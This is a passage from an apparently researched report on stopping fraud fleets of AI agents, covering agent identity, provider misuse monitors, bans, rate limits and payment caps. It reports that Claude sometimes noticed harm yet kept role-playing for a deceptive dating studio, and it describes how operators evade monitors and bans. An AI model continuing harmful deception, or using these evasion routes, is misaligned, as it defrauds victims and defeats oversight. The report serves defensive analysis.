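| Stolen card enrolled under a false name | Yes | Identity and card checks at enrolment |
| Stolen card number without a signed mandate | No, if the card company requires one | The refusal to issue a payment token |
| Honest user's agent hijacked by an outsider | Only if it stays within the user's limits | Narrow limits and a short expiry time |
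| Seller who never delivers | Yes | Checks on the seller, or a refund |

Most of the frauds described in this report resemble the last row. In the furniture scam that Squire simulated, the fraudster is the seller and the buyer pays willingly, so a signed mandate would only confirm that the buyer agreed.

Kathleen Peters of Experian, a credit-reporting company that sells fraud checks, says retailers will need to confirm four things when an agent shops for a consumer (Gerut, 2026, *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*). The consumer must have given permission, the agent must follow the consumer's intent, the agent must be allowed to buy as well as browse, and the person behind it must be a real consumer and not a criminal. Mandates cover permission well and intent partly. Confirming that the consumer is real depends on the enrolment check.

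### Would criminals identify themselves?

A fraudster has no reason to sign requests or join a register. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that some browsing agents do not identify themselves, which makes voluntary identification schemes ineffective against them. Some also run on the user's own computer, so their traffic comes from an ordinary home connection.

The usual reply is that services can refuse or restrict unidentified agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a telephone company could require an ID before connecting an agent, and a bank could require one for large transfers. Other services could accept unidentified agents but allow them fewer requests. A criminal would then have to accept poor access or use an ID that leaves a record.

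This reply is convincing when a service has a separate entrance for software, such as an interface for placing thousands of automated calls. It is much weaker when agents use the same pages and apps as people, because the service has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, since most human visitors' browsers don't sign requests either. Chan and colleagues note that puzzles meant to tell people from machines are unreliable. A dating app that wanted to exclude every unidentified agent would probably have to ask its human users for identification too.

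A service also cannot be expected to refuse its own agents. The Chinese dating studio owned the apps on which its personas operated, so only outsiders such as the app stores could have required the personas to identify themselves. Laws that require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI would apply to such a studio, but a studio that deceives its users would probably ignore those laws.

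### What honest users would lose

Requiring everyone to prove their identity would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. A breach of the identity records could put them at risk even if no website saw their names. South and colleagues add that an identity provider could follow a user's agents across services and build a detailed profile.

Part of this loss of privacy is avoidable. Meunier and Major advise companies to sign with a key that represents the company or the agent, not an individual. The website then sees the provider's name, while the customer's name stays in the provider's records. A customer of a hosted model loses little privacy this way, since the provider already knows the account. But the website cannot tell a fraudster from an honest customer of the same provider, and blocking the provider would shut out both.

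A provider could solve that problem by giving each customer a different code for each website. A website could then block one customer without learning who that customer is. But two websites could not tell that the same fleet was attacking them both unless the provider compared their complaints. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further and proposes a way for websites to limit wanted traffic without linking requests to a sender at all.

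### Who would decide which agents to trust

If websites admit only approved agents, the companies that approve them gain power over their competitors. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are useful but objects that Cloudflare's version lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access to websites. Visa decides which agents count as "Visa-approved". Representatives of Visa and Mastercard, the largest card networks, chair the payments group at the FIDO Alliance, so both companies will help write the rules for their own market.

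Identification also makes it easier for companies to block rivals' agents. Gerut reports that Amazon generally blocks other companies' shopping agents. Amazon cites security and privacy, but it also benefits when customers browse its pages themselves.

Under the draft standard for signing, anybody with a web address can publish a key, and a website can check it without asking Cloudflare or any other gatekeeper. The IETF working group's charter also includes an instruction to avoid bottlenecks. But a small website will probably rely on a list from the company that already filters its traffic, and a new operator who is not on that list may get no access. A right to appeal and several competing lists would reduce this risk more than the technical standard can.

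### The price of a false identity

A key pair costs almost nothing to create. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, regards this as an advantage and proposes that agents issue their own identities without a human sponsor. Other parties would judge them by a permanent record of their past dealings. A good record takes time to build, which discourages an honest agent's owner from abandoning it. But a fraudster can discard a bad record and start again, or behave well until there is an opportunity for a large enough theft.

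Verified identities cost more, but perhaps not enough to deter scammers. At the earlier figures of $85 for a scammer's profile and a hypothetical $500 taken from each victim, one successful scam would pay for almost six identities. An account that has passed a payment company's checks may well cost more than $85.

The result depends heavily on how many agents can share an identity. If one $85 identity can cover 1,000 agents, it adds less than nine cents to the cost of each. If a service allows only ten agents per identity, an operator with 1,000 agents needs 100 identities, costing $8,500, and the fleet has to defraud 17 people to cover that cost. Faster blocking raises the cost further because the operator must keep replacing identities. A requirement to identify agents would therefore cost a fraudster very little unless services also limited the number of agents per identity and acted quickly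 on victims' complaints.

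## Can model providers detect a criminal fleet?

If a fleet runs on a hosted model, every model call goes through an account, even if the fleet never identifies itself to websites. The provider can examine the requests and the accounts they come from. Providers do catch criminal fleets this way, but the published cases include only the fleets they found, so these cases don't show how many go unnoticed.

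Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators, describes how they detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible where the evidence allows, and then ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned. Most detection is automatic because staff could not read millions of conversations.

### Checking single exchanges

The simplest automatic check is a classifier that judges one exchange at a time. It can read either the text or the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe an activation classifier trained on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages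 in the test, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. It reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6%, so a provider could run it on all traffic.

The researchers, who work for the AI company Reflection AI, tested the classifier on only one model and only on hacking. Hacking tends to leave technical signs, such as commands and program code, whereas a romance scam may consist entirely of friendly conversation.

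The exchanges in the dating-app case resembled ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that none of them showed the deception or the charging. A lawful companion service may also tell its characters to stay in role, but its users know they are talking to software. The studio's false advertising and sale of coins took place outside the conversations. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

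Other crimes are also hard to recognise from a single request. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find ways around European trade controls, and each price enquiry, tender document and supplier search seemed ordinary on its own.

### Following a task over several requests

A monitor that reads a whole session can detect when harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful task. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. These included 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript at random, the monitors that judged the agent's actions had about a 95% chance of rating the harmful one as more suspicious.

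They were much worse at timing their warnings. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely if it came after the agent's first harmful step but before the crime was complete. In one of their examples, the agent sends a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back and mails the stolen data to the attacker. A warning after that last step is too late to keep the data from the attacker. On the divided tasks, every set-up often gave its first warning too early or too late.

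A late warning may be more useful against a fleet than against a single theft. A fleet that repeats the same fraud against thousands of people gives the provider many chances to detect it, and a warning too late for the first victim can still protect the rest. But in this test a language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools, so the monitors' scores may not carry over to real customers.

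### False alarms among a million accounts

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when criminals are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has one million accounts and that criminals control 100 of them. A test catches 99% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

criminal accounts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

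Only about 2% of the flagged accounts are criminal. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each, checking them all takes about 2,550 hours, or 64 working weeks for one person. Banning them all automatically would cut off 5,000 innocent customers. The assumed error rate is also optimistic. At the 5% limit that Alfano and colleagues used for sessions, a test of accounts would flag about 50,000 innocent customers.

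Judging linked accounts together can help a great deal. Suppose that the 100 criminal accounts belong to ten fleets of ten accounts each, and that the provider can sort all its accounts into groups of ten according to who controls them. It investigates a group only if the test flags at least three of the ten accounts. There are 120 ways to choose three accounts from ten, so if the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent group reaches three flags is roughly

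120 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.000015

Among 99,990 innocent groups, the provider should expect one or two false alarms.

| Rule | Criminal accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each account alone | 99 | about 5,000 |
| Require three flags in a group of ten | 100 | about 15 |
| The same, if one innocent group in 1,000 does work that looks criminal | 100 | about 1,000 |

Grouping accounts also makes a weak test useful. A test that detected only half of criminal accounts would still flag at least three of a fleet's ten accounts about 95% of the time.

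In the last row of the table, the errors are not independent. For example, ten employees of a security company may all ask a model to attack their clients' test systems, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of them will probably flag the others. The provider would then have about 100 innocent groups to investigate along with the ten fleets. That is manageable, but a flagged group is still much more likely to be innocent than criminal.

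### Linking accounts in practice

The calculation also assumes that the provider knows which accounts belong together. That is easy if the whole fleet runs under one account. Otherwise the provider has to rely on shared signals, such as payment details, network addresses, login times or identical instructions. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes similar methods on social networks and review sites, where software looks for accounts that post at the same times and use similar generated language.

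Providers can detect accounts that look harmless individually by linking them to other accounts. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. But thousands of unrelated customers may also share a signal, such as the same commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's own network address. A fleet's standing instructions are a better clue because they appear in every session started from the same definition. They show that the sessions have a common source, though not that the source is criminal.

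Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts as they happen:

1. A language model gives each conversation a score for suspiciousness.
2. Other software places the conversation in a cluster with similar ones from any account.
3. When a conversation looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

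The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic and compared this monitor with one that saw a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
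| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped, and it noticeably delayed only about 1% of requests. When six people spent two months attacking the monitor, it caught repeated attempts to get around a model's refusals, because the attackers reused similar wording across accounts.

These results are far from what a provider would need. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so other harmful requests in a "caught" campaign may have been answered. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless ones. A real provider probably has many more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The earlier *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*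 (2025) likewise found that monitoring across many separate conversations helped but that attackers could often defeat it.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied a harder case, where the provider has no payment or network data linking the accounts and can compare only their requests. Khilar added 50 cooperating accounts to records of real chatbot conversations, each sending about as many messages as an ordinary user. The campaigns were attempts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, rather than frauds, but the statistical problem is similar. Monitors that judged accounts separately caught almost none of the campaigns. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual requests caught the simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign.

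However, the cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was sensitive enough without raising too many false alarms. In the example above, criminals control 0.01% of the accounts. Innocent groups also set off the alarm. In an earlier round of tests, groups of three or ten accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions, as a customer comparing models might. One monitor flagged these groups in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged the real campaigns.

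The most encouraging result was that when the provider had already found 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. That figure is optimistic because Khilar assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and chose the thresholds with knowledge of the test data. Still, it suggests that comparing requests works better for extending an investigation than for starting one.

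A better classifier cannot fully make up for not knowing which accounts work together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that any monitor without this information is limited in what it can achieve. They conclude that providers need additional measures, such as reliable identity links or a cost for each new identity.

### What human investigators add

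Investigators can use information that classifiers don't receive, such as a company's advertising, a victim's complaint or a tip from another business, like WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian scam operation. In the dating-app case, the studio had also used Claude to build its apps, which probably helped Anthropic understand what the conversations were for.

One automatically blocked request can lead investigators to a much larger operation. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The content alone was ambiguous, because similar research can lead to vaccines, but the work was planned at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to the life scientists' platform described earlier, which served dozens of researchers.

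Human reviewers also have to identify legitimate activity. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer looking for fraud would have to distinguish deceptive dating services from lawful companion apps, sales teams and customer support, since all of these may run thousands of friendly conversations at once.

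### What happens after a ban

A ban stops the accounts it covers, but the operator can come back, as the operator of the scientists' platform did within days. Anthropic had also helped take down the platform's relay networks, but users still reached Claude through partners with zero-data-retention contracts. The developer then routed biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

Large operators may have replacement accounts ready. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. That is far more traffic than the dating network generated, and the campaign continued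 even though Anthropic was looking for such activity.

A provider can make it harder for banned operators to return by identifying the organisation behind the accounts and banning everything connected with it. Anthropic does this with reseller networks, and it can also require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail these checks. Most of the dating studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. A provider may therefore cut off a fraudulent fleet because of how its operator obtained access, without noticing the fraud.

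An immediate ban protects the people the fleet is contacting, but it also alerts the operator and may end the investigation before anyone has found the other accounts. Waiting for more evidence is easier to justify when the operator is copying a model than when a persona is talking to a seriously ill person.

### Sharing findings with other companies

Each company may see too little to recognise a crime that uses several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threats are rarely limited to one platform and that some operators use different AI models at different stages. In the dating-app case, a warning from Anthropic could give the other two AI companies a reason to look again at traffic that had seemed ordinary.

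Companies can share technical details more freely than customers' names and conversations, which are more sensitive. Anthropic published the dating network's web domains, app names and one of its network addresses, which any security team can search for. It privately gave Apple and Google the identities of the apps' publishers. A mistaken report could lead several companies to ban the same innocent person, so a company that receives a report should check it against its own records before banning anybody.

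### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

A provider can compare sessions only if it keeps them for some time, but many businesses have contracts under which it keeps nothing. Banks, hospitals and law firms want such contracts because their prompts may contain clients' secrets.

Khilar gives a formula that shows why storage matters. If a monitor calculates one score a week, the average time it needs to detect a continuing campaign is at least about

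ln(1/α) ÷ D weeks

where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and D measures how much the campaign changes the scores. With a 1% risk and an invented D of 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days would have lost the early ones by then, although it could keep the weekly scores without keeping the text.

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for business customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records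 each access.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed ways to compare sessions without keeping the text themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. Software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the text to appeal.

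Anthropic's version also lets customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It was in public beta by 25 November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

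Sending warnings to the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank's key or a bank employee is misusing the model. It would be a poor safeguard if the customer were the criminal, who would then know to change methods. OpenAI's design works better in that case because OpenAI also learns of the problem, but OpenAI's staff cannot check whether the software was right unless the customer shares the text.

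An ordinary fraudster is unlikely to qualify for either arrangement. OpenAI offers zero retention only to eligible business customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that it never applied to consumer subscriptions. The greater risk comes from an intermediary that has such a contract and serves its own customers, as the scientists' platform showed. A provider could limit that risk by requiring intermediaries to monitor their customers and ending its contract with any intermediary that doesn't.

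### Who should be told about a suspected crime

American law does not generally require a company to report a fraud it discovers, and for most crimes by fleets, the provider decides whom to tell. Some crimes and industries are exceptions. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and OpenAI notes that AI companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images flagged as such even under zero-retention contracts.

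The provider should notify the customer first if the evidence points to a stolen key or a hijacked agent, but not if the customer appears to be running the fraud. Victims can protect themselves if they find out early enough. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted victims as well as governments and other companies. The dating network's users would have been harder to reach, because a provider that sees a conversation does not necessarily know the user's name or address. The app stores could have identified the users who had bought coins.

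Reporting an account to the police requires stronger evidence than a classifier can supply. If the provider in the earlier example reported every flagged account, about 98% of the reports would concern innocent people. It makes more sense to report after a person has reviewed the case, or sooner if somebody's life is in danger. The provider also has to choose carefully which authority to tell. The surveillance platform in Mali was built for the state's intelligence service, so a report to the Malian government would have reached the operator's client.

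A legal duty to report serious fraud would make providers' behaviour more consistent and stop a company from staying silent to avoid bad publicity. It could also encourage providers to report every weak suspicion to protect themselves, which would overwhelm the police and expose many innocent customers. Limiting the duty to cases the provider's investigators have confirmed would reduce that problem, but a company could then avoid the duty by investigating less.

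### Open-weight models and checks by other companies

None of these methods works when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by months, so a criminal who uses one to avoid monitoring gives up little capability. A scam that consists of friendly messages may not need the latest model at all. The largest models still require expensive hardware, and if an operator rents a hosted copy to avoid that expense, the provider hosting it can see the activity.

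Banks, telephone companies and online platforms can check for fraud whatever model the fleet uses. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, a monitor banned suspicious accounts without needing access to the agents' prompts. When the malicious agents ran on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the monitor still cut the share of users they defrauded from 10% to 2%.

A bank can notice that many unrelated people are paying one new account, or that a customer is about to send most of their savings to a stranger. It can delay the payment and ask questions, although a scammer may have coached the customer on how to answer. Banks are best placed to stop investment fraud, in which a few large transfers cause most of the loss. A $40 purchase of coins in an app is harder for them to catch because it looks like any other purchase.

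Telephone companies can look for accounts that place thousands of short calls. In the United States, many calls carry a digital signature that shows whether the caller is entitled to use the number on the screen. The signature makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but it does not show whether the caller is honest or human. Telephone companies cannot read encrypted messages on services such as WhatsApp, where much of the conversation in a romance scam happens.

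App stores had the dating network's advertising, prices and customer complaints, so they could have found evidence that was missing from its conversations. The studio hid features from the stores' reviewers, so inspecting an app before release is not enough. A store can also buy coins as an ordinary customer a few weeks after release, ask several matches for a live video call, and compare the results with the promise that every profile belongs to a real person.

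## Would limits on volume, speed and spending work?

A model provider or a bank can limit how much an account does even if it has not detected a crime. They usually do this with a rate limit, which caps how many requests, messages or payments one account may make in a given time. Rate limits make a large fleet more expensive to run only if the operator cannot cheaply open more accounts.

### The token bucket

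Most rate limits use some version of an algorithm called the token bucket, in which the service keeps a count of tokens for each account. These tokens are unrelated to the text fragments a model reads or the signed files used for delegation.

1. The counter starts at its capacity, b.
2. It refills at a steady rate, r, but never rises above b.
3. Each request uses up one token.
4. When no tokens are left, the service refuses further requests or makes them wait.

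During a period T, an account can use the tokens it had at the start, which are at most b, and those added since, which are at most rT. So

number of requests ≤ b + rT

The capacity, b, limits sudden bursts, and the refill rate, r, limits sustained use. If r is 1,000 requests a day and b is 100, an account can make at most 1,100 requests in a day and about 107 in any ten minutes. A simpler cap of 1,000 a day that resets at midnight would allow 1,000 requests just before midnight and another 1,000 just after.

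### Why many accounts defeat a cap

An operator with N accounts can make N times as many requests as an operator with one, or N(b + rT). The largest of the campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 per account. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

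Other campaigns had much lower averages. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from the Chinese company Xiaomi over 20 days, through more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. The accounts that forwarded requests from Moonshot's customers averaged about six a day. A cap of 1,000 a day would not have affected the average account in any of these campaigns, although some accounts were probably far busier. A cap of ten a day would have affected Xiaomi's average account, but it would also have made Claude useless to an honest programmer whose coding agent makes hundreds of calls for one task.

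Large companies ran these campaigns, and a fraudster may not be able to afford thousands of accounts. But a fraudster can share a reseller's accounts with other customers, as DeepSeek and Xiaomi did with some of the accounts in the Alibaba campaign.

### What it costs to get around a cap

The cost of evading a cap depends on how many accounts the operator needs and how often they have to be replaced:

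cost per day = (messages per day ÷ cap per account) × (price of an account ÷ days it lasts)

The dating network handled about 169,000 messages a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message counts as one request, and that an account costs $10 and is capped at 1,000 requests a day. The studio would need 169 accounts, costing $1,690. That is about $120 a day if the accounts last two weeks, but $1,690 a day if the provider removes them after one day.

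The table varies these assumptions. The last column spreads two weeks of account costs over the 25,000 people the network reached in that time.

| Cap per day | Price of an account | Days it lasts | Accounts needed at once | Cost per day | Cost per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 14 | 169 | $120 | $0.07 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 1 | 169 | $1,690 | $0.95 |
| 100 | $10 | 1 | 1,690 | $16,900 | $9.46 |
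| 100 | $85 | 1 | 1,690 | $143,650 | $80 |

If users spent an average of $5 each on coins, the studio could easily afford the first two rows but not the last two. The difference comes from combining measures. Cutting the cap to a tenth, making accounts ten times as expensive and removing them ten times as fast each multiply the operator's costs by ten, so together they multiply those costs by a thousand.

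The measures affect honest customers differently. A low cap restricts heavy users, and expensive accounts deter new customers. Faster removal harms only customers removed by mistake, so it seems the measure to push furthest. But it works only if the provider can recognise criminal accounts, and those that send fewer messages may look more ordinary.

For fast removal to work well, the bucket must also be small. An account with a capacity of 1,000 and a refill rate of 1,000 a day can make 1,042 requests before a ban one hour later. With a capacity of 50 and the same refill rate, it can make only 92. A provider can therefore give new accounts a small capacity and raise it as they build up a record.

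Accounts are cheap partly because little is needed to open them, and what is needed is cheap. The first group of accounts in the Alibaba campaign used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and rented home internet connections. Identity checks would raise the cost of an account somewhat, but someone who steals an API key pays nothing and gets the owner's usage limits.

Caps are useful against crimes that need a large volume of messages, but they would do little against data theft. Anthropic describes one attack in the ShinyHunters cases that went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A theft like that might need only a few hundred model calls, and a cap low enough to prevent it would also stop most professional programming.

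### Where to put the cap

A fleet also needs ways to reach people and collect their money, so other companies can limit it.

| Who sets the cap | What they can limit | How an operator might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model calls and spending | More accounts, stolen keys or an open-weight model |
| Telephone or email company | Calls, texts or emails per number or address | More numbers or addresses, or an internet messaging app |
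| Social network or dating app | New profiles and messages to strangers | Bought profiles, or an app of the operator's own |
| Bank or payment company | The amount and speed of payments | More mules, or cryptocurrency |

A social network could limit how many strangers each profile can contact per day. This would affect fewer honest users than a limit on all messages, because most people write to the same few friends, while a fraud fleet constantly needs new targets. To reach 25,000 people in two weeks, a fleet has to approach about 1,800 new people a day. If each profile could approach only five a day, the operator would need about 360 profiles.

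The dating studio avoided such limits by owning the apps. On another company's app, its 4,700 personas would have needed 4,700 profiles, which would have cost about $400,000 at the earlier figure of $85 each. Such limits are harder for telephone companies to apply than for social networks, because a delivery firm or a doctor's surgery may have good reason to call hundreds of different people a day.

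### Payment delays and spending caps

A cap on payments is harder to evade than a cap on messages, because bank accounts are harder to get than email addresses. Suppose a fleet takes $500 from each of 40 people a day, or $20,000 in total. If a new bank account can receive only $1,000 a day, the operator needs 20 accounts. If each account costs $200 (an invented price) and lasts two days, the accounts cost $2,000 a day, a tenth of the takings. The operator also has to find and manage 20 mules, the people who hold the accounts, any of whom might keep the money or talk to the police.

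A delay gives the victim or the bank time to stop a payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The FBI's experience suggests that banks can often stop money when they act quickly. In 2023 its recovery team tried to freeze $758 million in 3,008 cases and froze $538 million, or 71%. But the team works on cases already reported, so the figure doesn't show how many victims would notice the fraud during a delay.

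Whether delaying a payment would prevent fraud probably depends on the type of fraud. Someone who sends money to a fake police officer may become suspicious after talking to a relative that evening, but a person who has been in love with a persona for months may use the delay to assure the bank that the payment is genuine.

A spending cap limits the loss even if the victim suspects nothing. Brazil introduced a cap of 1,000 reais on night-time transfers between individuals through its instant payment system, Pix, after robbers kidnapped people and forced them to transfer money. Such a cap works well against a robber who holds the victim for only one night. Under a daily cap of $1,000, a romance scammer can still collect $20,000 in 20 days, so the cap mainly gives the bank more chances to notice the fraud. Banks also have to make exceptions for large lawful payments, such as a deposit on a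 house, and a scammer can coach the victim to request an exception.

Payment companies can instead delay paying the seller. If a marketplace held the $70 delivery fee until the furniture arrived, the scam that Squire simulated would earn nothing. An app store could hold a new developer's income for a few weeks while complaints came in. The dating studio had a way around such a hold as well. Its apps, according to Anthropic, contained a browser that could send customers to outside payment companies, and the studio could hide this feature while a store reviewed the app.

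### Limiting use without identifying the user

Websites have trouble applying caps to visitors who have no account. Many people may share a network address through a VPN, and thousands of agents may come from one company's computers. Blocking the company would shut out its honest customers, and a single cap on all its traffic could restrict them too. Rescorla and Barnes note that a single cap will not be effective if the company has many customers and only a few of them visit the site, but that a cap for each customer will be.

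Anonymous credentials can enforce such individual caps without revealing users' identities. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a website needs to know only that a visitor is within the limit. The credential has to depend on something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a telephone number, or an attacker could create unlimited credentials.

The simplest version, Privacy Pass, works like this:

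1. The user's software picks a random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. An issuer that knows the user is entitled to, say, 100 tokens an hour signs the disguised number without being able to read it.
3. The software removes the disguise. The signature remains valid for the original number, and together they form a token.
4. The software gives the token to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

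The user can make 100 requests, and neither the website nor the issuer can tell who made them. But each token needs its own signature, and the issuer cannot cancel the tokens of a user who starts to misbehave.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes two newer designs that deal with different parts of this problem. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the user gets one credential and derives from it a fixed number of single-use tokens for each website. The tokens work in parallel, which suits an agent that makes several requests at once. But the limit applies separately at each website, so a fleet could use its full allowance at every site it visits. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden counter. The website checks that enough credit remains without seeing the balance, then issues an updated credential. The site can add credit for good behaviour, or cut off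 an abusive user by refusing the update, without learning who the user is.

A larger scheme, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let websites rely on one another's knowledge of their users. TechSpot reports that Cloudflare is developing it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. As Mozilla describes it, a company that already knows the user, such as a VPN provider with paying subscribers, vouches for them anonymously. Another company, which manages the limits for one or more websites, accepts that assurance and issues a credential with a hidden balance. An agent can carry its user's credential, or its operator can vouch for it directly if the website allows it.

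A thousand agents carrying one person's credential would have to share one allowance. But PACT limits use per subscription or telephone number, not per person, so an operator who buys 100 subscriptions gets 100 allowances. The company managing the limits also cannot see who vouched for a user. Mozilla explains that the company therefore has to give every new credential the same starting allowance, set to suit the least reliable source it accepts. A fraudster would buy credentials from that source.

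The blog rud.is (2026) objects that PACT would encourage people to farm tokens and so move the abuse to the companies that vouch for users. The likely remedy would be hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that the device is running approved software. Device makers would then decide who could use the web freely, which is the outcome Mozilla wants to avoid.

Privacy Pass is already widely used. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), the company's network handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses. Apple uses similar tokens so that its customers don't have to solve puzzles to prove they are human.

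The use of this technology to limit agents is much less advanced. Cloudflare's manual, *Privacy Pass*, says that production uses for rate limiting "are still in development". *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), a draft standard from March, describes ARC. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring whether to limit AI agents with ACT. PACT was not yet working at the end of July, according to Manic's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026). The cryptography works at a large scale, but its effect on criminal fleets is unknown.

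### Limits that operators set themselves

Lawful operators can also limit their own fleets, which would reduce the harm from over-broad goals and hijacked agents. Singapore's government published guidance on this in January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it in May and June (IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The recommendations include limiting agents' powers and access, requiring human approval at certain checkpoints and letting agents use only approved services, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

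The operator who told the 500 agents to "make me lots of money" could have prevented much of the harm by giving them narrow permissions. An agent that answers buyers' questions does not need to accept deposits or log in to other companies' systems, and the operator's software can block both.

Spending limits need to cover the whole fleet. A limit of $100 per agent still lets 500 agents spend $50,000, and they could spend more if each agent they start receives a new $100. The operator can prevent this by setting one limit for the fleet and making agents share their budget with any they start. A limit on each API key also restricts what a thief can spend with a stolen key.

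Human approval works only for a small share of actions. If each of 500 agents asks for approval four times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, staff would need about 67 hours a day to check them all. They would soon approve requests without reading them. An operator might instead require approval only before an agent logs in to a new system, takes money from a new customer or deletes data, and check a sample of everything else afterwards. Those later checks need logs that show which agent did what and under which permission, and that the agents cannot alter.

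Finally, the operator needs a way to stop the fleet. OpenAI described its own precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This applies to OpenAI's research jobs, not to its customers' agents. At the dating network's average rate, a fleet would send about 70 messages in 35 seconds, compared with about 56,000 if it ran for eight hours overnight.

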